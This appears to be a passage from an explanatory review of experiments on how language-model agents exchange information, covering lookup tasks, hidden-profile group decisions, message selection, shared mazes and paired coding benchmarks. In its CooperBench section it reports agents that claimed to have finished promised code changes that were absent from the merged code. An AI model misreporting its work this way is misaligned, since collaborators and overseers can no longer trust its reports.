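Choosing what to send is hardest when the sender does not know what the receiver needs. In the lookup task, one agent has a maintenance manual that lists K error codes and whether each requires a service, and another agent knows which code has appeared. If the agent with the manual has to speak first, its message must contain enough information for the other agent to look up any of the K codes.

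Theorists call this problem INDEX, and a short proof in *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) shows why the message has to be long. Suppose the entries are random and the reader may be wrong with probability e. After reading the message, its uncertainty about any one entry is at most

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits

The reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about each entry, so the message must remove at least 1 − h(e) bits per entry, or K × (1 − h(e)) in total. For a given error rate, this minimum grows in proportion to the length of the table. It is 8 per cent of K if the reader may be wrong a third of the time, and 92 per cent of K if it may be wrong only 1 per cent of the time.

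*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) points out that the problem becomes trivial if the agent with the error code speaks first. That agent can name one of K entries in log₂ K bits, rounded up, and the other agent can reply in one bit.

| Entries in the table | One way, no errors | One way, 1% errors | Asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 bits | at least 59 bits | 6 + 1 = 7 bits |
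| 1,024 | 1,024 bits | at least 941 bits | 10 + 1 = 11 bits |

Chu and Shen tested 50 manuals with 16 entries and 50 with 64. Each fact in a message looked like "E017=1", which takes about seven tokens to convey one bit. A program that didn't know the code could send seven entries within 64 tokens, and the right entry was among them in 29 of 100 cases. The reader got 74 cases right, so it must have guessed many of the others correctly. Exactly half the entries in each manual were "service", so the entries it saw hinted at the rest. When the agent with the code asked first, both Qwen models got 100 of 100 right and delivered only 28 tokens on average. When everyone knew the code from the start, both methods scored 100.

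Language models did worse than the program at choosing entries blind. Qwen3.5-27B scored 69 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 66, partly because their instructions suggested sending at most five entries. Qwen3.5-9B sent fewer than three on average.

Much of the benefit of asking came from the table's original format, which wasted tokens. One hexadecimal digit can hold four yes-or-no entries, so a 64-entry table needs only 16 digits, and the whole message, including the error code, takes about 30 tokens. With this format, the reader got all 50 sampled cases right without anyone asking a question. A 1,024-entry table takes about 240 tokens even in hexadecimal. Under the 64-token limit, sending the part that fit gave 18 correct answers out of 25, while asking first gave 25.

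Asking first saves delivered tokens but uses more computation, because three model calls replace one. With the 64-token limit and the original format, Qwen3.5-27B processed and generated about 12,200 tokens per case when its agents asked first, compared with 4,700 when the program sent seven entries. With 1,024 entries, asking first took 42,600 tokens, compared with 5,100 for reading the complete hexadecimal table. Asking first is therefore better over a slow radio link, but sending the whole table may be preferable when all the agents run in one data centre.

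The agent with the code also has to send a request for the entry. Gemma-4-E4B's message left out the code in 32 of 50 cases, almost always because the message was empty. The model got 35 cases right this way, compared with 37 when the program sent what entries it could. The answer was correct in all 16 cases where both the code and the right entry reached the reader. Three more runs with some randomness in the model's output had the same problem, and asking first didn't lead to more correct answers in any of them.

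Qwen3.5-9B omitted the code much less often. It made 18 errors across both ways of taking turns and every message limit, all after the code had failed to arrive. In 17 of them, the reader still gave its answer a probability of 0 or 100 per cent, so someone who saw only these answers would not have known that a message was missing.

### When the whole message arrives

With a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B received the complete hexadecimal table of 1,024 entries in all 25 cases but answered only 22 correctly. To look up entry 700, for example, the model has to count to the 175th digit and convert it into four bits. It could use up to 4,096 tokens to reason. When Chu and Shen repeated the test with identical prompts and an allowance of 32,768 reasoning tokens, the model answered all 25 correctly.

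Three errors in 25 cases are weak evidence of how often such failures happen, but the repeat shows what caused these three. The hexadecimal table only required more time to reason, unlike the raw context that distracted Qwen3.5-9B in the tests by Xie and colleagues. A dense message can therefore take extra reasoning time to decode, in addition to the bandwidth needed to deliver it.

The limits on what estimates and one-way messages can convey apply to any model, but the failures to ask and to decode may not generalize. All three models are small, the questions are artificial and have yes-or-no answers, and the relay program prevents agents from exaggerating or arguing. A stronger model would probably not send an empty message when its only task is to pass on an error code.

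### Group decisions with hidden facts

HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions, comes closer to ordinary discussion. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts its design from the *hidden profile*, a type of social psychology experiment. Everyone in a group knows some facts that point to a wrong answer, and each member also has private information. The members must combine their information to find the right answer, but nobody tells them that they know different things.

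In one task, four village leaders have to choose where to evacuate. They all know that a city across the bridge has well-stocked hotels, that a town beyond the tunnel has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a school on a hill. One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the school, since the hill still has a driveway. As with the connector types, each private fact means little until someone combines it with another, so a leader has no obvious reason to mention it.

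Li and colleagues tested 15 models. Agents that each had part of the information and discussed it were right 30.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents that had all of it. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best in discussion, at 67.1 per cent. Human groups had the same difficulty on three of the tasks, where discussion raised their accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, while people with all the facts scored 60.4 per cent. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of 25 years of such experiments, which found that human groups discuss shared information substantially more than private information.

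To find out where the agents went wrong, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways on 18 of the tasks:

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two facts per round and a reason to doubt the leading option | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| A program adds everything each agent knows to its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

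The models could evidently use the facts once they had them. They failed mostly at choosing which facts to share, though the instruction to keep each reply to one or two sentences also contributed. An agent typically has one private fact and about four shared ones, and it doesn't know which is which. It can state the private fact in one sentence, but it can't easily fit everything it knows into such a short reply. The condition in the last row of the table removes both the length limit and the need to choose.

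Longer discussions did not reliably help. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 did better with 15 rounds than with five, then got worse at 20. An instruction to share all information raised its score on these tasks to 46.7 per cent, well below the 73.3 per cent it reached when it had all the facts. Larger groups gained less from talking. Groups of three improved by 35 percentage points and groups of seven by less than one, although the largest groups were tested on only five tasks.

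Newer models still have this problem when they discuss freely. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave all 65 tasks to groups of four agents running on Qwen3.8-27B. The groups were right 36.9 per cent of the time when agents posted messages on a common board, 68.8 per cent when they debated for two rounds, and 95.9 per cent when each agent simply forwarded its private facts. A single agent with all the facts and the same token budget was right 94.2 per cent of the time. The gap between the last two results is about one task in 65, so they are best treated as equal.

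According to He and colleagues, debate produced weaker results because of what the agents sent. An agent that writes "I think we should go to the town" is sending a conclusion drawn from part of the evidence, and the others tend to adopt it in place of the facts they lack. The cable agents' "50 per cent" was the same kind of message. When the agents attached comments to their facts, accuracy was 88.1 per cent, lower than with the facts alone, and in one case a comment misled an agent that could see every fact.

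In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) searched the agents' discussions for their private facts. In groups running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, only 1.7 per cent of private facts appeared in full in any message. The text search missed paraphrases, so the true share is probably higher. But a decision maker given the whole transcript was right only 25.6 per cent of the time, compared with 35.9 per cent when given no notes and 89.7 per cent when given all the facts. Telling agents to give their evidence before a recommendation raised the accuracy of decisions made from the transcript by 31 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B but made no detectable difference for Qwen2.5-7B.

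These scores don't show how often agent teams fail in general, because the shared facts in every HiddenBench task point to the wrong answer, whereas in a real team they will often point to the right one. Li and colleagues also filtered the 57 of the 65 tasks that GPT-4.1 wrote, keeping only those that the model solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only some of them.

### Choosing what to send under a cap

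Forwarding every fact works when each agent has one or two. When there are too many to send, someone has to choose among them, and Imel and colleagues tested two obvious rules for doing so on a second set of tasks. The first rule keeps the facts that bear on the decision. The second keeps the facts that the fewest agents have mentioned. They limited a decision maker's notes to 60 per cent of the space that all the facts would need, and varied which facts everyone knew.

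Selecting facts by relevance worked poorly in the hidden-profile arrangement, where everyone knows the misleading facts. In one task, a hospital is choosing a scanner supplier. One company passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Both facts are relevant, and notes that keep only the first are accurate but lead to the wrong choice. In this arrangement, the relevance rule scored 20 to 32 percentage points below the rule that kept rare facts, which reached about 97 per cent on two of the models. But keeping rare facts helps only when those facts are the useful ones, and when Imel and colleagues averaged over all the arrangements, it did no better than choosing facts at random (64.0 against 64.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B).

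The format of the notes also affected accuracy. Each line began with the names of the agents who had stated that fact, and the models gave more weight to facts with many names, even though those facts had many names only because the experimenters had given them to every agent. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had all the facts in the hidden-profile arrangement, removing the names raised its accuracy from 72.8 to 97.2 per cent.

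Another way to choose is to measure what each piece of text does to the receiver's answer. Dong and Lin (2026), in *BANDMAS*, do this for teams in which several agents each read one document and a final agent answers a question. Their system works as follows:

1. Each reading agent writes a message with four parts: a claim, the evidence for it, any uncertainty, and a request for information. The system treats each part as a separate piece.
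2. On practice tasks, the system runs the final agent several times with different pieces and calculates a value for each one.
3. From these values, it learns to predict the value of a new piece from features such as its type, sender, length and position, without running the final agent.
4. In use, it ranks the new pieces by predicted value and sends each one that still fits under a limit in bytes.

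The value in the second step is

½ × [(score with only this piece − score with nothing) + (score with everything − score with everything except this piece)]

The score combines the quality of the answer with the quality of its supporting evidence. More than half of the pieces had a measured value of zero, and between 5 and 14 per cent made the result worse.

Dong and Lin tested the system with the small model Qwen3-4B on three sets of questions. The SciFact questions are about whether scientific abstracts support a claim, and the questions in the other two sets require several documents to answer. The scores below are for the answers alone and run from 0 to 1. The relevance rule, which ranks pieces by how well their words match the task, had the same limit as BANDMAS.

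| Questions | Everything sent | Relevance rule | BANDMAS | Bytes saved by BANDMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.617 | 0.425 | 0.679 | 64.2% |
| HotpotQA | 0.273 | 0.134 | 0.290 | 77.3% |
| FanOutQA | 0.219 | 0.116 | 0.234 | 53.2% |

On HotpotQA and FanOutQA, BANDMAS saved more than half the bytes without a visible loss. Its gains over sending everything are smaller than the variation between runs, so they may be noise. Its advantage over the relevance rule is statistically clear with this model, but may depend on how tight the limit is. When Dong and Lin repeated the SciFact test with Qwen2.5-7B, whose messages were several times longer, the relevance rule scored 0.683 and BANDMAS 0.702.

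The smaller messages saved little time. On HotpotQA, the final agent took 626 milliseconds per question instead of 703, and on SciFact the difference was only five milliseconds. Even the full messages were short, at most about 4.4 kilobytes per question, so the difference in sending time would be unnoticeable over an ordinary internet connection. Over a link of 25 kilobits per second, which the researchers used to simulate heavy traffic, the full HotpotQA messages would take 1.4 seconds to send and the selected pieces 0.3 seconds.

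The value formula also works poorly for evidence that is useful only in combination. Suppose a reader is right half the time without any message and always right once it has both connector types. One type alone adds nothing, but removing it from the complete set lowers the score by 0.5, so its value is 0.25. If two agents instead send the same decisive fact, either copy alone adds 0.5 and removing one from the complete set changes nothing, so each copy is also worth 0.25. The formula therefore gives all four pieces the same value, even though one copy of the fact is enough and one connector type alone is useless. The system records which evidence belongs to which claim, but it does not use these links when it decides what to send.

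## Pairs of agents that must talk to finish a job

The groups in the last section had to settle on a single answer. Agents that act together over many steps have more to agree on: what their words refer to, who does what, and whether each has actually done its part. Two experiments tested whether pairs of language-model agents can do this when they can coordinate only by writing to each other.

### Half a maze each

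In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a 6 × 6 maze to solve together. Walls made up about 30 per cent of the cells, and the route from start to goal took seven to nine steps on average. Each agent got its own map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed every cell. The agents wrote to each other for up to 50 turns. They could move only one cell at a time, and only when both agreed on the move. Nobody told them how to describe cells or moves.

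A map has only 36 symbols, so an agent could paste all of it into its first message, and its partner would then know the whole maze.

The researchers also tested each model alone, giving it either the complete maze or both partial maps, which it had to combine. With the partial maps, it had exactly the information that a pair had between them. A solo agent wrote down its whole route at once and then had one chance to review it.

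Because the agents could describe their moves in any way they liked, another model, GPT-4.1, read each conversation and listed the moves that both had agreed on. A program then tried many ways of reading the coordinates, such as row first or column first, and kept the one most favourable to the agents. The score is

(a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the distance still left from the last valid position. If the shortest route takes eight steps and the agents stop two steps short, they score 0.75. They can also score below zero by ending up further from the goal than they started.

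Half of the 32 models solved nearly every maze when shown the whole maze. About a third did significantly worse when given two partial maps, and almost all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone. The table shows six of these pairs.

| Model, paired with a copy of itself | Mean score | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
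| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

GPT-4.1-mini can solve these mazes alone, but two copies working together almost never reached the goal. The drop in performance was especially large for distilled models, small models trained to imitate larger ones.

The grading accounts for some of the failures. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes explored separately, and the program counted this as a failure although the rules did not clearly forbid it. GPT-5's few failures came from a coordinate format that the program did not recognise. When o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded a sample of the conversations, the average score barely changed. But for 29 per cent of the runs that GPT-4.1 had counted as successes, at least one of them disagreed, so the success rates are less certain than the scores.

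The pairs had room to talk more. Most conversations ended within 20 to 40 messages, typical messages had fewer than 100 tokens, and failed runs rarely reached the 50-turn limit. But the need to communicate is not the only difference between the solo and paired conditions, because a pair also has to keep track of its position over dozens of messages. Davidson and colleagues did not test a solo agent that moves one step at a time, or a pair in which both agents see the whole maze. Either test would have helped show how much of the drop comes from exchanging information.

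### A wall in the wrong place

One conversation between two copies of Grok-3 shows how a pair can exchange the right facts and still go wrong. The cell to the right of the start was open on the first agent's map, so it suggested moving to (1, 2), meaning row 1, column 2.

The second agent could see a wall directly below the start, in row 2, column 1. It wrote the column first, so it reported the wall at (1, 2), the label its partner had just used for the open cell. Comparing the start (1, 1) and goal (5, 5) did not reveal the mix-up because both read the same in either order. The first agent believed the report over its own map, apologised, and supported a move down instead, which would have taken the pair into the real wall. The first agent had also wrongly described the cell below the start as open when its map did not show that cell.

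Noting that the row came first would have taken a few tokens and prevented the confusion. Psychologists use *grounding* for the work people do in a conversation to make sure they mean the same things. In one run, o3 opened by listing every row of its map, explaining how it numbered the cells and asking about the ones it could not see. GPT-4.1-mini opened by describing only the symbols and the cells next to the start. Many of the smaller models never shared their maps and asked about one cell at a time.

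Davidson and colleagues had language models rate the conversations of 53 pairings for signs of grounding, such as sharing maps and agreeing on the start and goal. Pairings with more grounding tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69). Conversations in which the agents planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, compared with 0.47 for those in which they went step by step. Stronger models tend to do both and are also better at mazes. The researchers adjusted for this by sorting the models into three levels of strength, but such a rough adjustment may not remove the whole effect of model strength.

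### Who speaks first

When a strong model worked with a weak one, the result often depended on which of them opened the conversation.

| First speaker | Second speaker | Mean score | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

When o3 spoke second, it partly copied its partner's style, so it did not protect the pair as well as its ability to refuse any bad move might suggest. In one run, GPT-4.1-mini opened by proposing a step to the right, and o3 replied by discussing the next few cells rather than laying out its map as it had when it spoke first.

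Speaking order mattered for only some pairs. o3 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.76 whichever model started. A model sometimes scored higher with a different model than with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.90 with Grok-3-mini when Grok-3-mini opened, almost twice its score with a copy of itself. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, two weak models from different companies, scored lower together than either did with a copy of itself.

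Based on these results, Davidson and colleagues tested *relay inference*, in which a strong model writes only the opening message and a weak model takes over after the partner replies. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When o3 instead joined a conversation between two weak models partway through, it helped less the longer they had been talking.

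Davidson and colleagues credit the clear coordinate system that o3 introduced. But o3's opening messages could also describe its half of the map, which weak models often failed to do. A test in which o3 explained the coordinates but described no cells would show which of the two helped.

### Two features in one codebase

In the maze, both agents work on the same route. Programmers more often divide the work and combine the parts afterwards. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether pairs of coding agents can do this, using 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents start from the same code, and each has to add a different feature. The features are compatible and small, with about 52 changed lines on average. But in 77 per cent of the tasks, even the reference solutions conflict when a program merges them.

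Each agent sees only its own assignment. It can edit and run its own copy of the code but cannot see its partner's copy. It can send a message at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next prompt. Each agent can take up to 100 actions, and raising this limit did not improve the results.

At the end, a program merges the two agents' copies of the code. If both agents have changed the same passage, this causes a *merge conflict*. The program first tries to keep both versions, and if that fails, a small language model tries to resolve the conflict. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

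For comparison, a solo agent built both features, and other pairs worked without being able to send messages.

| Model | Solo agent | Pair with messages | Pair without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Across the five models, solo agents succeeded 1,039 times and pairs that could exchange messages succeeded 558 times, a drop of 46 per cent. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 30 per cent, and adjusting for task difficulty gives 41 per cent. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

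The agents spent up to 20 per cent of their steps on messages, split about evenly between plans, questions and updates. Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models but did not significantly increase the number of tasks any model completed.

The merging procedure helps explain this. With an ordinary merge and no repairs, GPT-5's pairs succeeded in 13.9 per cent of tasks without messages and 20.4 per cent with them. After automatic repairs, both figures were 27.9 per cent. The messages had mostly prevented conflicts that the repairs could fix anyway. On a project without automatic repairs, messages might have been well worth sending, at least for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

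### Three thousand words and one missing bit

Avoiding conflicts was also not enough to make the features work together. In one task, two agents had to extend a function that sorts items into groups. One had to add a setting for whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group, and the other had to add a setting for reversing the order of the groups. These subtasks were coupled because both settings had to go into the short list of settings at the top of the function, where separate edits would cause a merge conflict.

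The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about who would edit which lines. To avoid a conflict, the second agent put both settings into its version. It then announced that the function would treat "CA" and "ca" as different by default. The missing information was one bit, the true or false value of that default. The correct value was the opposite of the one announced, and the first agent had used it in its own code, but neither agent noticed the contradiction.

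Khatua and colleagues conclude from such cases that agents can coordinate *where* to edit but neglect *what* the code should do. The prompt may have encouraged this. It included instructions to prevent merge conflicts, share exact line ranges early, and coordinate line by line, but none to agree on default values or on how the features should behave together.

Some habits were associated with fewer conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4 per cent of runs ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5 per cent otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific lines and files more often and asked fewer questions relative to the number of plans they sent. Khatua and colleagues suspect that pairs ask questions when they are already having trouble. Early plans may likewise be more common on easier tasks, although they were associated with fewer conflicts at seven of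 eight difficulty levels.

### Why pairs do worse

Pairs could do worse than solo agents because information gets lost between them, because agents break their commitments, or because training has prepared the models only for working alone. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- *Expectation* (42 per cent). One agent clearly explains what it is doing, and the other carries on as if that work did not exist. In one run, an agent had heard exactly where its partner would insert some code but still wrote its own part as if the code would not be there.
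- *Commitment* (32 per cent). An agent does not do what it promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged code.
- *Communication* (26 per cent). The agents fail to exchange something they need, for example because one asks which of two approaches the other prefers and never gets an answer.

By this count, about three quarters of the failures happened even though the agents had communicated their plans. In the expectation failures, the receiver did not use information that was in the message, so these are failures of utilisation, the last of Chu and Shen's three requirements. With only 50 runs, each percentage could easily be off by more than ten points. GPT-5 also failed 337 tasks when it worked alone, compared with 469 in pairs, so many of the tasks it failed in pairs were probably too hard for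 it even alone.

The controls address lost information better than they address the other explanations. In the maze, the solo agent with both partial maps also had to combine them, so that step cannot explain why pairs did worse than that agent. Information could still get lost in the pair's conversation, and a program that sent both maps to both agents would show how often this happened. In CooperBench, pairs did about as well without messages as with them, so the messages neither caused the drop nor repaired it. But even the pairs with messages never saw each other's assignment or code, while the solo agent saw both and could test the features together. Letting each agent open its partner's copy would show how much of the drop comes from this isolation.

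No experiment here isolates the effect of broken commitments. An agent that is told "I have added the check" cannot verify it. Khatua and colleagues suggest, but did not try, having agents paste the relevant lines of code into their messages and test the combined code before declaring the work finished. They also suspect, without having tested it, that models learn to distrust claims they cannot check, which is sensible with a user who may be trying to mislead them but harmful with a teammate.

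*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier classification of failures, places more weight on how people build the system. It distinguishes flaws in a system's design, misalignment between its agents, and poor checking of the finished work. The three causes in CooperBench all fall under misalignment between agents. But some of the same failures also fit the other two categories, because the prompt stressed line numbers and neither agent could test the merged code. A developer could change the prompt and let agents test the merged code without training a new model.

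Hao Zhu, one of the lead researchers on CooperBench, argues in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) that models "are trained not to use language in a social manner". Stanford HAI partly funded the study. Zhu may be right that training is to blame, but the study did not compare models with different training. It also reports no results for human pairs, and human programmers can normally look at each other's code. A more direct test would compare a model trained for teamwork with a copy without that training. A later section covers similar work on agents trained to communicate.

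GPT-5 lost almost nothing by working in a pair on the mazes, which suggests that a general-purpose model need not do badly when paired. But in CooperBench it had 42 per cent fewer successes in pairs than alone, so a model that is good at one kind of coordination is not necessarily good at another.

All the models in both experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Davidson and colleagues released the first version of their study in November 2025, and the two most successful models in CooperBench were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stanford HAI reported in June 2026 that the best coding agents lose nearly half their ability when working in pairs, but the figures came from those two models and may not hold for models released in 2026.

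## One agent or a team on the same budget

A team of agents may do better than a single agent because it divides the work or because it uses more computation. Three agents that each write 2,000 tokens of reasoning use 6,000 in total, and one agent with 6,000 tokens might do just as well.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, describes an earlier study of debate in which extra computation could explain the whole gain. Models averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy when they answered once and 71.5 per cent when five copies debated. But taking the most common of the five copies' first answers, before any copy had read another's, gave 74.7 per cent. This vote also used less computation, since the debate began with the same five answers. Across nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and the study reported a baseline that drew several answers.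 In 53 of them, the team did no better than that stronger baseline.

### Five designs

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to compare solo agents and teams on equal terms. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, which gave 260 combinations of model, task set and design. The designs differ in their *topology*, the pattern of who can send messages to whom:

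- *Solo.* One agent does the whole task in its own context.
- *Independent.* Three agents work without seeing one another's results. Each sends its result to an aggregator, which joins the three together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- *Centralised.* A lead agent divides the task among three workers, checks what they send back and can give them more work, for up to five rounds. The workers cannot message one another.
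- *Decentralised.* Three agents all message one another in three rounds of debate and then settle on an answer.
- *Hybrid.* A lead agent directs the workers, who can also send one another a limited number of messages.

Every design used the same prompts and tools. Kim and colleagues say they also matched the designs on reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per task, and on the maximum number of iterations (cycles of reasoning and acting).

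Their own figures cast some doubt on whether the budgets were equal. The settings they list allow 10 iterations for the solo agent, 27 for a decentralised team and 45 for the workers of a centralised team. The solo agent and the centralised team also had almost the same success rate, but the solo agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. The teams probably had more computation in total, so the cases where they did worse than the solo agent are stronger evidence than the cases where they did better.

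*Coordination overhead* is what a team spends beyond what a solo agent would. Kim and colleagues describe it in terms of tokens, but their percentages match the number of turns:

overhead = (team's turns − solo agent's turns) / solo agent's turns

A centralised team took 27.7 turns on average and a solo agent 7.2, so the overhead is 20.5 / 7.2, or 285 per cent.

| Design | Turns per task | Overhead | Mean success | Error amplification (trace-level) |
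|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 5.1 |

On average, the three kinds of team that communicate took 3.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as the solo agent and succeeded about as often.

### Where teams won and lost

The averages hide very large differences between tasks. The changes in this table are relative to the solo agent's score, so +80.8 per cent on financial analysis means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent of tasks.

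| Tasks | Solo success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web browsing (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
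| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

On a sixth set, Terminal-Bench, where agents type commands into a computer, independent teams gained 1.7 per cent and centralised teams lost 19.2 per cent. Each model attempted only 20 of these tasks and 20 of the software tasks, so a single score on either set could be off by about 20 percentage points.

The financial questions divide easily. In one run, one worker researched regulation and news, another researched company filings, and a third researched the effects on operations. The lead agent then combined their findings. A solo agent ran its searches one after another and covered less.

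PlanCraft tasks require agents to craft an object in the game Minecraft. A solo agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes an instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third worker had anything useful to do.

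Kim and colleagues attribute the losses in PlanCraft to coordination, which uses up budget that the agents need for reasoning. That cannot be the whole explanation, because independent agents send one another nothing and they lost the most. Dividing the iterations among three agents may have left each with too few to finish, or the aggregator may have spoiled good plans by combining them with bad ones. Running a solo agent on a third of the budget would help distinguish these two explanations.

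More agents also need more turns. From the averages for each design, Kim and colleagues estimate that a team of six would take about 69 turns and a team of ten about 157. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little to reason with. Yet when they varied the size of the team from one to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, so the limit depends on the model and the design. (A later section covers groups of a thousand.)

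### Errors with and without a check

The error amplification of 17.2 in the last column of the table of designs does not mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a solo agent. That would be impossible, because the solo agent already fails 53 per cent of the time.

Kim and colleagues use this name for two measures. The *task-level* measure is the team's failure rate divided by the solo agent's. For independent teams, the averages give 63.0 / 53.4, or 1.18, and Kim and colleagues report values of about 1.1 to 1.3. The *trace-level* measure estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, and is 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. This estimate comes from the tokens in each run's records, but the paper defines it in words, without a formula.

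It is unclear what the trace-level figure means for an independent team. In the same analysis, independent teams had no coordination failures, because they do not coordinate, and they took only 58 per cent more turns than a solo agent. Trace-level error amplification also had no significant effect of its own on success in the statistical model described below.

Solo agents left out something they had already established in 15.8 to 25.2 per cent of cases, compared with 8.3 per cent for centralised teams and 24.1 per cent for independent teams. Teams in which a lead agent or other agents review the work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than the solo agent, averaged across designs. However, 12.4 per cent of cases in hybrid teams had a new kind of error, such as a misread message or two agents taking the same job.

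Checking probably catches errors, but teams with a check also took more than twice as many turns as independent teams, and the extra computation may account for some of the improvement. The independent design is also a weak baseline because it lacked a majority vote, which could have discarded one agent's mistake with little computation and no messages between the agents.

### Can a formula pick the design?

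Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 260 results to predict a system's success rate from properties of the AI model, the task and the team. They used cross-validation, testing the statistical model on each fifth of the results in turn after fitting it to the other four fifths. Its predictions explained only 37% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373).

Most of that 0.373 has little to do with communication. A much simpler model, which uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360. Adding overhead, error amplification and the other terms increased the parameters from four to 20 and improved the score by 0.013, while scores varied between parts of the data with a standard deviation of 0.170. The AIC, a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, favours the simpler model. Kim and colleagues also used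 the same value of each coordination measure for a design on every task, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of overhead from that of errors.

The full model was much better at choosing between designs. It identified the best one in 87 per cent of the held-out cases, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice and 54 per cent for a model based on ability alone. A model can rank designs correctly even when it forecasts their success rates poorly. For example, it might predict 30 and 40 per cent for two designs whose true rates are 50 and 60 per cent.

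But the held-out cases came from the same six sets of tasks as the rest, so the data used to fit the model already showed, for example, that teams do badly at PlanCraft. Kim and colleagues also tested the model's predictions on web browsing with three newer language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. For all three, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best, scoring 56 per cent. Hybrid teams actually scored between 39 and 44 per cent, and a centralised or decentralised team did best each time.

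The best-known result from this model is that teams stop helping once the solo agent succeeds in more than about 45 per cent of tasks. This is plausible because a team has less to add when one agent already does well. The cut-off comes from dividing one coefficient (0.040) by another (0.236) and converting the result to a success rate. The first coefficient is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the true cut-off could be well above or below 45 per cent.

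The evidence that gains shrink as the solo agent improves is also weak. The effect was no longer significant (p = 0.105) when Kim and colleagues allowed for the similarity of results on the same set of tasks. Systems still did significantly better on tasks where the solo agent did better, but this is unsurprising and doesn't show whether teams help. The 45 per cent rule matched 94 per cent of the cases on the software and terminal tasks. On the office tasks, though, decentralised teams gained 5.6 per cent over a solo agent that already succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time. A developer could use the 45 per cent rule as a reason to try a solo agent first, but not as a substitute for testing.

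### Equal reasoning budgets

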